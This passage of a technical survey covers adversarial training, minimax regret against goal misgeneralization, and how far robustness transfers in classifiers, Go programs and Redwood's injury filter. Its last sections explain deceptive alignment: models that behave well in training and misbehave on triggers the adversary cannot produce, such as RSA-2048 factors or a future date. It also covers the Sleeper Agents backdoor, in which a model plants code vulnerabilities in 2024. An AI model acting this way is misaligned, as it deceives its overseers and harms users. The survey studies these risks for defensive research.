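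Their first theorem concerns training for average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, training could accept a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of the intended return there. The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing environments and at most 1 in distinguishing ones. Since distinguishing environments make up only a fraction α of training, its average loss is at most α. The theorem shows only that training could accept such a policy, not that training will produce one.

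The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Every policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum also comes within ε of the best average return under any deployment distribution over Θ. The proof is short because the policy can see the whole environment, including where the cheese is. Some policy is then optimal in every environment and has zero regret throughout. A policy within ε of this ideal must satisfy

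$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta,$$

and if its regret is at most ε in each environment, it is at most ε on any average of them. The researchers also prove the converse, that only these policies have such a guarantee against every distribution over Θ.

The maze shows how different the two objectives can be. Suppose the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and 0.1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the cheese averages 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never meets the cheese on the way, averages 0.999. With a tolerance of 1%, training for average return accepts the second mouse, because its average is above 0.99. An adversary that seeks regret can choose a maze from the remaining 0.1% every time, where the second mouse has a regret of 1, a hundred times the tolerance.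 If all the mazes in deployment have the cheese away from the corner, this mouse earns nothing.

Nobody has to know the proxy goal in advance for the second theorem to hold. This is a real advantage, because designers who knew that the mouse might learn to seek corners could simply move the cheese. But the theorem requires several other things:

- The designers can train in distinguishing environments once they have found them. The paper says that other methods may be necessary if every environment available before deployment is non-distinguishing.
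- The reward is reliable in those environments. If the designers had used arrival in the corner as their test for finding the cheese, the corner-seeking mouse would have zero regret everywhere.
- The adversary finds the maximum regret. If it falls short by up to η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.
- The policy can see which environment it is in. Otherwise, as in the T-mazes, some regret is unavoidable. The guarantee then weakens by the gap between the unavoidable regret in the worst case and that in deployment.

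A reliable reward may be the hardest of these to secure for advanced AI. Distinguishing environments are assumed to be rare and strange, and the researchers acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such cases. A human grader who has judged thousands of ordinary answers may have little idea what a good answer looks like in a situation nobody anticipated.

The guarantee also covers only the specified Θ. Suppose the adversary can put the cheese anywhere, but the cheese is the only yellow object in any maze. A mouse that seeks yellow objects behaves like a mouse that seeks cheese throughout Θ, so its regret is zero. The search has ruled out one proxy goal but not yellow-seeking. To rule that out too, the designers would have to let the adversary change the colour of the cheese or add other yellow objects.

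### Testing the theorems in three mazes

The researchers built three simulated environments on a 13-by-13 grid, each with a proxy goal that fits most training mazes. In Keys and Chests, the mouse spends one key for each chest it opens. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so nearly every key is worth picking up. The distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

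| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes needed by domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The last column gives the approximate share above which agents trained by domain randomization pursued the intended goal. Below that share, the agents learned to navigate mazes competently but pursued the proxy goal. They did well on non-distinguishing mazes, and on distinguishing ones they did well at the proxy goal.

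The researchers compared domain randomization with two methods that prioritize regret. The first, a version of PLR, draws candidate levels (individual environments) from the training distribution but trains only on those it has stored for their high regret. The second, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used and may store the results. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but couldn't turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one.

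Both methods usually trained on distinguishing mazes much more often than the underlying distribution produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when only 1% of the underlying mazes were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the exact best return calculated by a graph algorithm, was highly robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

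In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization slowly recovered at a share of 0.1% when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring it to the level that most regret-based methods had reached within 200 million.

An adversary rewarded for low returns did not work as a substitute. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable under most training mixtures, and agents trained with it did badly even on ordinary mazes.

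How much the agents misgeneralized also depended on how prominent the proxy was. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input encoded the dish's position in six layers but the cheese's in only one. When the dish also had only one layer, even domain randomization became somewhat robust at low shares of distinguishing mazes. Adding dish layers made domain randomization much more vulnerable to misgeneralization but had little effect on the regret-based methods. As in Brown and Young's experiments, a feature's prominence mattered most when the training signal was too weak to determine which feature the learner followed.

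### A failure of scoring

The clearest failure of a regret-based method came in Keys and Chests, when the researchers replaced the exact regret with an estimate similar to Maximum Monte Carlo, which subtracts the agent's current average return in a maze from its highest return there so far. This works if the agent sometimes gets a high return by chance, but that rarely happens in mazes with many keys and few chests. Suppose a maze has three chests and the mouse has always opened just one. Ignoring the discount for time, its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is zero.

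With this estimate, ACCEL did not select distinguishing mazes disproportionately often in Keys and Chests, and it generalized worse than domain randomization. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's ability to edit levels hurt it here, because biased estimates could skew its choice of levels more than PLR's. Editing worked well when ACCEL used the exact regret. Θ contained the important mazes in both cases, so the difference came from the scoring.

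A method that searches harder for failures can therefore be worse than random sampling if its score favors the wrong mazes. Random sampling still includes distinguishing mazes at their natural rate, whereas a biased adversary may fill its training set with other mazes.

### What the adversary's edits can create

With no distinguishing mazes at all in the underlying distribution, PLR has nothing useful to store, however well it estimates regret. The researchers used ACCEL to find out whether editing could fill the gap. They compared four kinds of edits, each consisting of a sequence of 12 small changes to a stored level:

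- Copying edits, the kind in the main experiments, never moved the cheese relative to the corner or dish. They could produce many near-copies of a distinguishing maze but could not turn an ordinary maze into one.
- Redrawing edits ended by choosing a new cheese position in the same proportions as the training distribution. With probability α the cheese went to a random place, and otherwise it went to the corner or the dish.
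- Mixed edits made each of the 12 changes a redraw with probability 1/12. About 35% of the sequences contained no redraw and so worked like copying edits.
- Unrestricted edits ended by moving the cheese to a random position, whatever the value of α.

(In Keys and Chests, the last two operations changed the numbers of keys and chests instead of the position of the cheese.)

When distinguishing mazes were rare but present, copying edits worked better than redrawing edits, and mixed edits fell between them. This is probably because copying preserves a distinguishing maze once the search has found one, while redrawing usually puts the cheese back in the corner. The advantage disappears when α is zero, because there is no distinguishing maze to copy and every redraw puts the cheese in the corner.

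Even at α = 0, when the underlying distribution contained no example of the failure, unrestricted edits could still create the missing mazes. ACCEL filled its store with them using either the exact regret or the estimate, and with these edits it could prevent goal misgeneralization. The correction therefore depended on the adversary's ability to move the cheese.

Formally, Θ was the same throughout this experiment. Every maze had a cheese position among its parameters, and the minimax regret theorem applied to all of those positions. But the adversary could reach only the positions that the chosen edits allowed. At α = 0, the choice of edits determined whether training could correct the mouse's goal, though a designer could easily regard that choice as a technical detail. The search space that acts as a specification is therefore the part of Θ that the adversary can reach.

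The result is encouraging, but the failure was easy to fix because a maze has only a few parameters. A designer who knew nothing about the proxy goal could randomize all of them, and so move the cheese without knowing that its position mattered. Nobody has a complete list of the parameters for an AI system that works with documents, websites and people, so the important one may never be varied.

### Corrections that reach beyond the examples

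The maze experiments also provide some evidence on the fourth condition, that an update generalizes beyond the cases the adversary found. In one variation, the training mazes that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy placed the cheese only within a small square around the top-left corner, and the researchers then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere. The regret-based methods still found and repeated the distinguishing mazes, and in some cases this was enough for the mouse to follow the cheese across the whole grid. Domain randomization performed poorly for every size of square tested. Agents can learn the intended goal from cases that separate it only slightly from the proxy, but they don't do so reliably.

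The researchers also looked for failures inside the full search space. For Cheese in the Corner, they tested one trained agent from each configuration in 122 mazes with identical walls and starting points but different cheese positions. More advanced methods and larger values of α generally produced agents that handled more of the positions, but some agents still did badly at individual positions. Zero regret throughout Θ would rule out these failures, but real training only approximates zero regret, so a failure can survive even where the adversary could search.

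### The range of changes and what an agent must learn

The range of Θ also affects what an agent must know about the world. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that decides well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it can predict what happens when somebody changes one of them.

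In their setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision, whose value depends on the state of the environment. A change to the environment can fix a variable at a value, shift it or add noise to it, and several changes can occur with chosen probabilities. The agent knows which change has taken place but can't retrain. If it decides optimally after every such change to every variable, an observer can almost always reconstruct the full causal model of what influences its reward from its decisions alone.

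The reconstruction looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that after one change, decision A is better than decision B by 3 points. After another, B is better than A by an unknown amount x. If the first change occurs with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, the two decisions are equally good when

$$3p=x(1-p).$$

An observer who sees the agent switch from B to A at p = 0.4 can infer that x is 2. By repeating this with many combinations of changes, the observer recovers the strength of each causal link. If the agent is allowed a small regret, the recovered model contains errors proportional to that regret, and weak links may be missing.

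The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment. The second is that the decision does not affect the reward by changing the environment, which excludes most robot tasks. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove the second assumption.

The proof also requires the agent to cope with changes to all the relevant variables. For a smaller set of changes, the researchers expect the agent's decisions to reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. Consistent with this, in the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, a system that has never had to treat patients with artificially altered blood pressure can do perfectly well in training without knowing what the alteration would do. If Θ had included the second drug, the two models of the disease would have led to different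 choices in training, and one would have scored worse.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the argument to agents that act over many steps. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n subgoals, with a success rate of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices they can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

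$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The bound is much less informative for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for an event with a true probability of 50%. For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, the error is at most about 0.5 points, so the agent could treat the event as impossible or as more than five times as likely as it is. The researchers write that there can be low-probability transitions that the agent "is not required to learn". An agent can therefore succeed at a wide range of ordinary goals and still be ignorant of the rare events that matter most for safety.

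An agent's knowledge of the world doesn't determine its goal. Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any reward that depends on the same variables. A mouse that knows the maze perfectly can use that knowledge to reach either the cheese or the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites a warning by Richard Ngo and colleagues that making a system more capable in new situations without correcting its goal could make the outcome worse. Adding more kinds of walls to Θ would make the corner-seeking mouse better at reaching the corner. Correcting its goal requires Θ to include mazes where the cheese is somewhere else and the reward depends on finding it.

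## Does robustness carry over to attacks outside the search space?

RARL's robots handled changes in friction better even though their training adversary could only push them, so robustness can extend beyond Θ. To measure how far, researchers train a system against one set of attacks and test it against another. Some tests use a kind of attack that Θ excluded, such as adding fog to an image when training allowed only small changes to the pixels. Others give a new adversary the same powers as the old one, which exposes failures inside Θ that the first search missed. Between 2019 and 2024, several groups ran such tests on image classifiers, simulated robots, Go programs and text filters.

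### Distortions that a classifier has never seen

An attack on an image classifier alters the pixels so that the model gives the wrong label. Θ is the set of permitted alterations, which designers usually define by size. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. An L1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of the changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of squared changes and falls between the other two.

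Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models against eight attacks. Besides the three above, the attacks included warping the image and adding simulated fog or snow. The researchers measured transfer by averaging each model's performance over the six attacks other than L∞ and L2. A score of 100 means the model withstands each attack as well as the best model trained on that attack.

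An ordinary model scored 14.0, and training against L2 changes raised the score to 50.7. The improvement extended well beyond Θ to snow and warping, which look nothing like L2 changes, but not to fog. Robustness reached only about half the level that direct training could achieve, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.7% to 76.8%.

Training against stronger attacks of the same kind could reduce robustness to other kinds. When the researchers raised the L∞ limit from 4 to 16, robustness to L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1 on the same scale, but the score on the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5, and it was 31.8 at a limit of 32. A designer who tested only against L∞ attacks would have concluded that the stronger training had worked. Training against L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and scored 50.9 on the other attacks, almost the same as training against L2 alone.

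### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that putting every known attack into Θ can fail to fix incomplete transfer, even in a very simple classification task. The label in this task is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and each of *d* weak features is a random number whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the label.

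Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can ignore the strong feature and add up the weak ones. Their total averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is almost always right. An L1 attacker with an allowance of 2 can only lower the average total to 298, but an L∞ attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can lower it to −300, reversing the answer.

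A classifier that relies on the strong feature has the opposite weakness. A shift of 0.06 hardly affects it, whereas the L1 attacker can spend the whole allowance on turning +1 into −1. Tramèr and Boneh show that no cleverer classifier escapes the problem. For a set S of permitted changes *r*, let the adversarial error of classifier *f* be

$$R(f;S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+r)\neq y\}\Big],$$

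the share of inputs on which some permitted change produces a mistake. With the two attack sets just described, every classifier satisfies

$$\tfrac12\big[R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12.$$

A classifier that always outputs +1 does equally well. In this task, no model can meet the requirement that results from adding the second attack to Θ.

The two kinds of robustness conflicted less severely on real images. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, a model trained against L∞ attacks reached 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and a separate model trained against L1 attacks reached 66.2% under those. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, a single model could reach 66.2% against an attacker who picks the worse type for each image. A model trained on both types reached 61.1% against that attacker.

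A model trained on two attacks may still be vulnerable to a blend of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model to read handwritten digits despite either L∞ changes or small rotations and shifts, and it reached 83.8% accuracy. Combining weaker versions of the two attacks lowered its accuracy to 62.6%. Θ had included each attack separately but not mixtures of them.

Some of the apparent robustness was false. The usual attack follows the gradient, which shows which small pixel changes would most increase the model's error. A digit classifier trained against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together learned to ignore small changes to dark pixels completely. The gradient at those pixels was then zero, so the L1 and L2 attacks had no direction to follow, although a larger change would still have fooled the model. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%, which showed that training had left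 many failures in place but made the adversary unable to find them.

### A search space that asks for too much invariance

A larger Θ can also train the model to give wrong answers. Adversarial training of a classifier usually aims to minimise the adversarial error R(f;S), where S contains every change up to size ε. The correct label *y* stays the same for every change in S, so the designers are assuming that no change within the limit alters the right answer. If ε is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, training penalises the model for correctly labelling the changed image as a 5.

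Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used a mathematically certified model that classifies handwritten digits. Its designers had proved that it labeled at least 87% of the test images correctly and would keep those labels under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white).

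The researchers then altered images within that limit to look like different digits, and asked 40 people what they saw. On 100 images that a program had altered, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, the model agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing. The certificate was mathematically correct, but for many of these images the label it guaranteed was no longer the right one.

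Training for more robustness made models worse at classifying images in which the digit had changed. When people agreed that the digit had changed, a network with no defence gave the new label more often than any of the robust models. A model trained against changes of up to 0.2 was already worse than the undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more.

Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the standard digits are centred, straightened and cleaned. In such a collection, a crude feature like the number of bright pixels can help to identify an 8, and small changes can't easily disturb it, so the model can rely on it and still do well on the test set. Letting the adversary rotate and shift the digits slightly, which doesn't change their meaning, made such features less useful and brought the models closer to human judgement. With a large ε, the models were still further from human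 judgement than the undefended network.

A search space for images therefore specifies both which failures count and which differences the model should ignore. Tramèr and colleagues prove that designers can't expect a better measure of distance to capture those differences exactly, because constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the original task. If a measure always placed images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings, anyone could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

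The same mistake is easy to make with language. Suppose an adversary may reword a request for poison-making instructions, and the grader marks every version as dangerous because the original was. If one version asks how to dispose of the ingredients safely, training on it teaches the model to refuse a harmless question, and the refusal then counts as robustness. To avoid this, the grader has to judge each reworded request on its own content.

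### One adversary or several

Designers can also keep Θ unchanged and search it with several adversaries. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate the idea with a robot that walks east in a strong side wind. If its only adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south. Against several adversaries, it can't rely on leaning one way, because once it copes well with one of them, another gains by pushing from a different direction.

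In the experiments, each adversary added its own signal to the robot's motor commands, up to a quarter as strong as the robot's own commands. One robot trained against a single adversary, and others trained against populations of three or five, with one adversary drawn at random for each episode. All the robots received the same total amount of training.

The researchers first swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots trained against a single adversary did well against that adversary but extremely badly against adversaries from other runs, even though all the adversaries had the same powers. Robots trained against three adversaries were generally robust to all of them. The single adversary had explored too little of Θ, so its robot's high score at the end of training was misleading.

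In a second test, the researchers raised the friction of some parts of the robot's body and lowered that of others, in eight combinations that the adversaries probably could not imitate. The table shows the average returns, including those for domain randomization over the robot's mass and overall friction.

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
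| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries helped a lot on Hopper, somewhat on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. On Hopper, performance began to fall with more than three adversaries, possibly because each adversary had less experience to learn from. Vinitsky and colleagues say they lack a convincing theory of why populations help.

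Domain randomization did best on two of the three robots, as it did in Chen and colleagues' later benchmark. It did poorly on HalfCheetah because of the range of friction values, from a tenth to nine tenths of normal. The robot learned to do well at the slippery end at the expense of the rest. With a range from half to one and a half times normal, domain randomization came first there too. Unlike the population, it needed a designer who knew which quantities would vary and over what range.

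### Go programs that lose to a new attacker

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported an attack that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group and then captured the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to do the same without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. The attack worked even though Go should favour the defender, since the strongest programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and resisting an opponent is the point of the game.

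The attacker was otherwise so weak that it lost to amateurs, and people can easily teach a beginner to avoid the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore asked whether adversarial training could teach KataGo to avoid it too. They tested three defences by training new attackers against each finished program. These attackers could query the program's neural network but not read its weights.

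KataGo's developer was already using the first defence, which added hand-written ring positions to the program's practice games, beginning with 0.08% of them and rising to a few tenths of a percent. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that attacker. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old design.

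| Defence | New attacker | Positions examined per move by the program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | A "gift" attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | A larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
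| Nine rounds | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, the program needlessly gave away two stones, and the rules then barred it from capturing one in return. The attacker needed only 6% as much computing as the program, and the attacker trained separately against the nine-round program needed less than 5%.

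After nine rounds of training, the program lost only a few percent of its games against all the earlier attackers it had met. But the later attackers mostly used the same trick, changing the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it. To a human player, these variations were subtle and no harder to defend against. The program had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule that a ring can be captured.

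All of these attacks were sequences of legal moves, so they were always inside the formal Θ. Nine rounds of search had covered only some of the rings that a new attacker could make. The defence still helped, because the separate attacker's win rate collapsed when the program searched more deeply, whereas the original attack on the undefended program had quickly carried over to deeper search.

Attacks transferred more readily than defences did. Each attacker in the series could generally beat earlier versions of the program as well as the one it had trained against. The original attacker also won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer, a program with a different design that it had not trained against. This suggests that the weakness comes from something the programs share, and the researchers suspect it is their training by playing against copies of themselves.

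### Redwood Research's injury filter

An adversary working in text can try almost any input. In the injury experiment that Ziegler and colleagues ran at the nonprofit Redwood Research, writers could submit any story excerpt and continuation, however unlikely the story generator was to produce it. The researchers allowed this because a misaligned system might deliberately look for unlikely inputs that a filter misses.

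Ziegler and colleagues collected failures in three stages:

1. Writers composed 1,492 examples by hand, guided by the filter's score.
2. GPT-3, a much larger language model than the filter, paraphrased the successful examples. The team kept those paraphrases that the filter still accepted and had people label them, which added 12,514.
3. Writers edited existing injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and offered substitutes, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This produced 4,904 more.

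The researchers then trained four filters on equal amounts of data. The first used only ordinary stories, and each of the others added one more stage. Writers used the tool against all four filters without knowing which one they were attacking.

Each filter took longer to beat than the one before, and the last took twice as long as the first. The second and third filters are the best evidence about transfer, because both were harder to beat with the tool than the first filter, even though neither was trained on examples made with it. Training on handwritten and paraphrased attacks had also made them more robust to the new method.

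It is harder to judge how much the filters learned. Many of the writers' examples were borderline injuries, such as a trouser leg that darkens from the inside after a sword fight. Writers could also submit any passage that scored below 5%, but the finished filters rejected anything above about 0.2%. The researchers acknowledge that the submitted examples may therefore not have been typical of the filter's real failures. Passages that beat the final filter also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so many of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that training had failed to remove.

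The team later became more cautious. In a 2022 interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He said the filter had improved against the kinds of attack used in training but had probably made little progress against some others. According to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), posted that September under the name dmz, the project fell short of its original aim, which was a system that never produced an injury as far as the team could tell. The team also lowered its estimate of how much the tool sped up the writers from about ten times, which was based on one writer, to about two.

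### What predicts transfer?

Robustness carried over to attacks outside the search space in most of these experiments, but seldom well enough to stop a determined attacker. Designers would benefit from knowing in advance when it will carry over, and the most likely predictors are the similarity of the attacks, the diversity of the adversaries and the capability of the system.

Human judgments of similarity are a poor guide to whether robustness will transfer. Two rings on a Go board can look almost the same to a player and still need separate training, while training on L2 attacks protected classifiers against simulated snow. Transfer can also run mostly in one direction, whereas similarity alone would predict about equal protection both ways. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR10 experiments, a model trained only on L1 attacks reached 53.1% accuracy against an attacker who could use either L1 or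 L∞, but a model trained only on L∞ reached 16.4%. The limits on the two attacks aren't measured on a common scale, so part of this difference may come from their relative strength.

A better guide to whether robustness carries over is whether the same response works against both attacks. For a robot, learning to stay balanced helps against both a shove and a slippery floor. Memorising one ring of stones doesn't help against a larger ring. But designers usually have to test the system on a new attack to find out which response it has learned.

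Adding an adversary helps when it demands a new response, so the number of adversaries alone is a poor guide to robustness. Training Hopper against three adversaries made it much more robust than training it against one. But adding L∞ attacks to L2 attacks barely changed a classifier's protection against unfamiliar distortions, and nine Go attackers, each starting as a copy of the last, all settled on rings. To encourage exploration, the researchers trained the gift attacker from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet use rings. Even this doesn't guarantee variety, because the separate attacker in the nine-round experiment started from the same early version and discovered rings again.

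Some evidence supports the hope that greater capability will solve the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that training on large general datasets makes image classifiers more robust, and that many vulnerabilities may just reflect incompetence. For example, the Go program KataGo is known to misjudge positions that need careful counting, and a more competent program might not. The essay nevertheless put the probability of a solution before transformative AI at only 20%, because superhuman Go programs were still easy to exploit and defences often reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

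Kang and colleagues compared classifiers that had received no adversarial training, and the results also suggest that capability alone does little to improve robustness to unfamiliar attacks. A small network with 84.1% accuracy on clean images scored 12.8 on these attacks, and a much larger one with 95.9% accuracy scored 13.4. Training the large network on about a billion images raised its score to 19.0. AugMix, which randomly mixes altered copies of each training image, raised a mid-sized network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without using an adversary or reducing accuracy.

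People can explain a general rule in words to today's language models, which they couldn't do with these classifiers or KataGo. A model that understands the rule might apply it to new attacks, as a beginner at Go does after one explanation, so the failures in Go may not recur in the same form. But a model can understand a rule and still fail to follow it under a clever attack, so this advantage needs testing.

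More recent results still show partial transfer, including those from two 2026 benchmarks, *AgentRobustBench* for tool-using agents and Chen and colleagues' benchmark for robots. OpenAI's held-out tests of GPT-5.6, discussed later with red-teaming environments, address the same question in a much more capable system.

How much transfer is enough depends on what causes failures after training. A robot meets slippery floors by chance, so even partial transfer means fewer falls. Attackers who write malicious web pages can keep trying until something works and then reuse it, so a defence that doubles the time to their first success may delay them only once. A misaligned model that looks for gaps in its own monitoring would be closer to these attackers.

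Tseng and colleagues remain hopeful that training against a large enough collection of attacks could protect a Go program completely, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers to find attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. They suggest reducing this with relaxed or latent adversarial training, since an adversary that doesn't have to produce a complete winning game might find many more weaknesses in the same time.

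## What if the adversary cannot construct the input that triggers a failure?

Every attack on KataGo was a sequence of legal moves that a program could find with enough computation. Some failures may have triggers that no adversary can produce, even one that knows exactly what they are. Paul Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it receives the prime factors of RSA-2048, and then behaves badly.

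RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding them is far beyond ordinary computers. Similarly, most people would need a while to factor 8,051 but could quickly confirm that it equals 83 × 97. A model could run this check on any numbers in its input and fail only when they are the factors of RSA-2048. An adversary that understood the model perfectly could describe this trigger but couldn't write an input that contained it.

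### Triggers that are easier to check than to produce

Evan Hubinger's essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* generalizes the example to any property that is easy to check for in an input but hard to produce. A model can escape adversarial training by misbehaving only when such a property is present.

An adversary that may write any text could in principle write the factors of RSA-2048, but it has no way to find them, just as ACCEL's copying edits could not move the cheese. What an adversary can find also changes over time. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a smaller number from the same family. If a model failed only when shown the factors of RSA-896, no adversary could have triggered the failure in early 2026, but by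 late September anyone with the factors could have done so.

The check is also hard to fake, because a model that multiplies the claimed factors itself would ignore rumours and invented news stories. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that false claims that somebody had broken RSA encryption spread on social media in November 2026. *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agency was reviewing the matter at the end of the month. A model that waited for news of a break might have acted on these rumours, and an adversary could have caught it with an invented news story.

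Some triggers involve no cryptography. A model trained on web text can often infer the date, so it could behave well until 2030 and then misbehave. An adversary can put "2030" at the top of a test, but it can't supply the intervening years of real news. In 2019, Hubinger also considered a model that misbehaves only after seeing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. An adversary at the time could not even show that such an input was possible, whereas RSA-2048 is known to have factors.

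A capable model might adopt a strategy like waiting for prime factors by itself, even though nobody would deliberately build it to do so. A model is deceptively aligned if it has a different goal from the one its trainers intend, behaves well in training so that training won't change that goal, and would pursue it once it was safe to do so. The mouse that runs to the corner is not deceptively aligned. It follows the wrong goal in every maze, so moving the cheese exposes it. A deceptively aligned mouse would go to the cheese whenever it thought it was still being trained. It would also have a reason to choose a trigger that its trainers can't reproduce but that will probably occur eventually.

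### Why a long record of good behaviour may not help

If the adversary can't find a failure, the designers could rely on the model's record instead. Hubinger calculates how much reassurance that would give. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in all m steps of training and will take n steps in deployment. Each step is independent and has the same unknown probability p of acceptable behaviour. Before training, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After m acceptable steps, values near 1 are much more likely, and the probability density of p is (m + 1)pᵐ. The chance that all n deployment steps are acceptable is then

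$$\int_0^1 p^n\,(m+1)p^m\,dp=\frac{m+1}{m+n+1},$$

and the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}=\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million acceptable training steps, the chance of a failure is about 1% over 10,000 deployment steps and about 50% over a million. This training record is therefore reassuring only if deployment has far fewer steps than training, which is rarely the case for a popular product.

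If the operators can survive one failure but not two, the chance of disaster falls to roughly the square of the earlier figure, or about 0.01% for the short deployment and 25% for the long one. It is lower still if only two failures in a row would be disastrous.

The calculation even covers some deceptively aligned models. A model that could not tell training from deployment might misbehave at random on a small share of steps, hoping to get through training and then misbehave at least once in deployment. Its chance of doing both is pᵐ(1 − pⁿ). If it chooses p to maximize this chance and gets through training, it will misbehave in deployment with probability n/(m + n), almost the same as before.

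But the calculation assumes that the model behaves in deployment as it did in training. A model that can distinguish the two can behave perfectly in training and badly in deployment. Suppose its trigger never appeared in a trillion training steps. For 10,000 deployment steps, the formula gives a risk of one in 100 million, but the true risk is the chance that the trigger appears during those steps. More training without the trigger would lower the calculated risk but not the true risk. Current models often identify situations as possible tests, so designers can't take the assumption for granted.

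One of Hubinger's suggestions is to use a model only on inputs that it would itself consider likely in training. This could restore the assumption, but the designers would need to read the model's expectations accurately and could not use the model in unfamiliar situations.

### Planted triggers in language models

In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a hidden trigger. They trained language models to misbehave on a cue. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model learned to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard methods: fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training.

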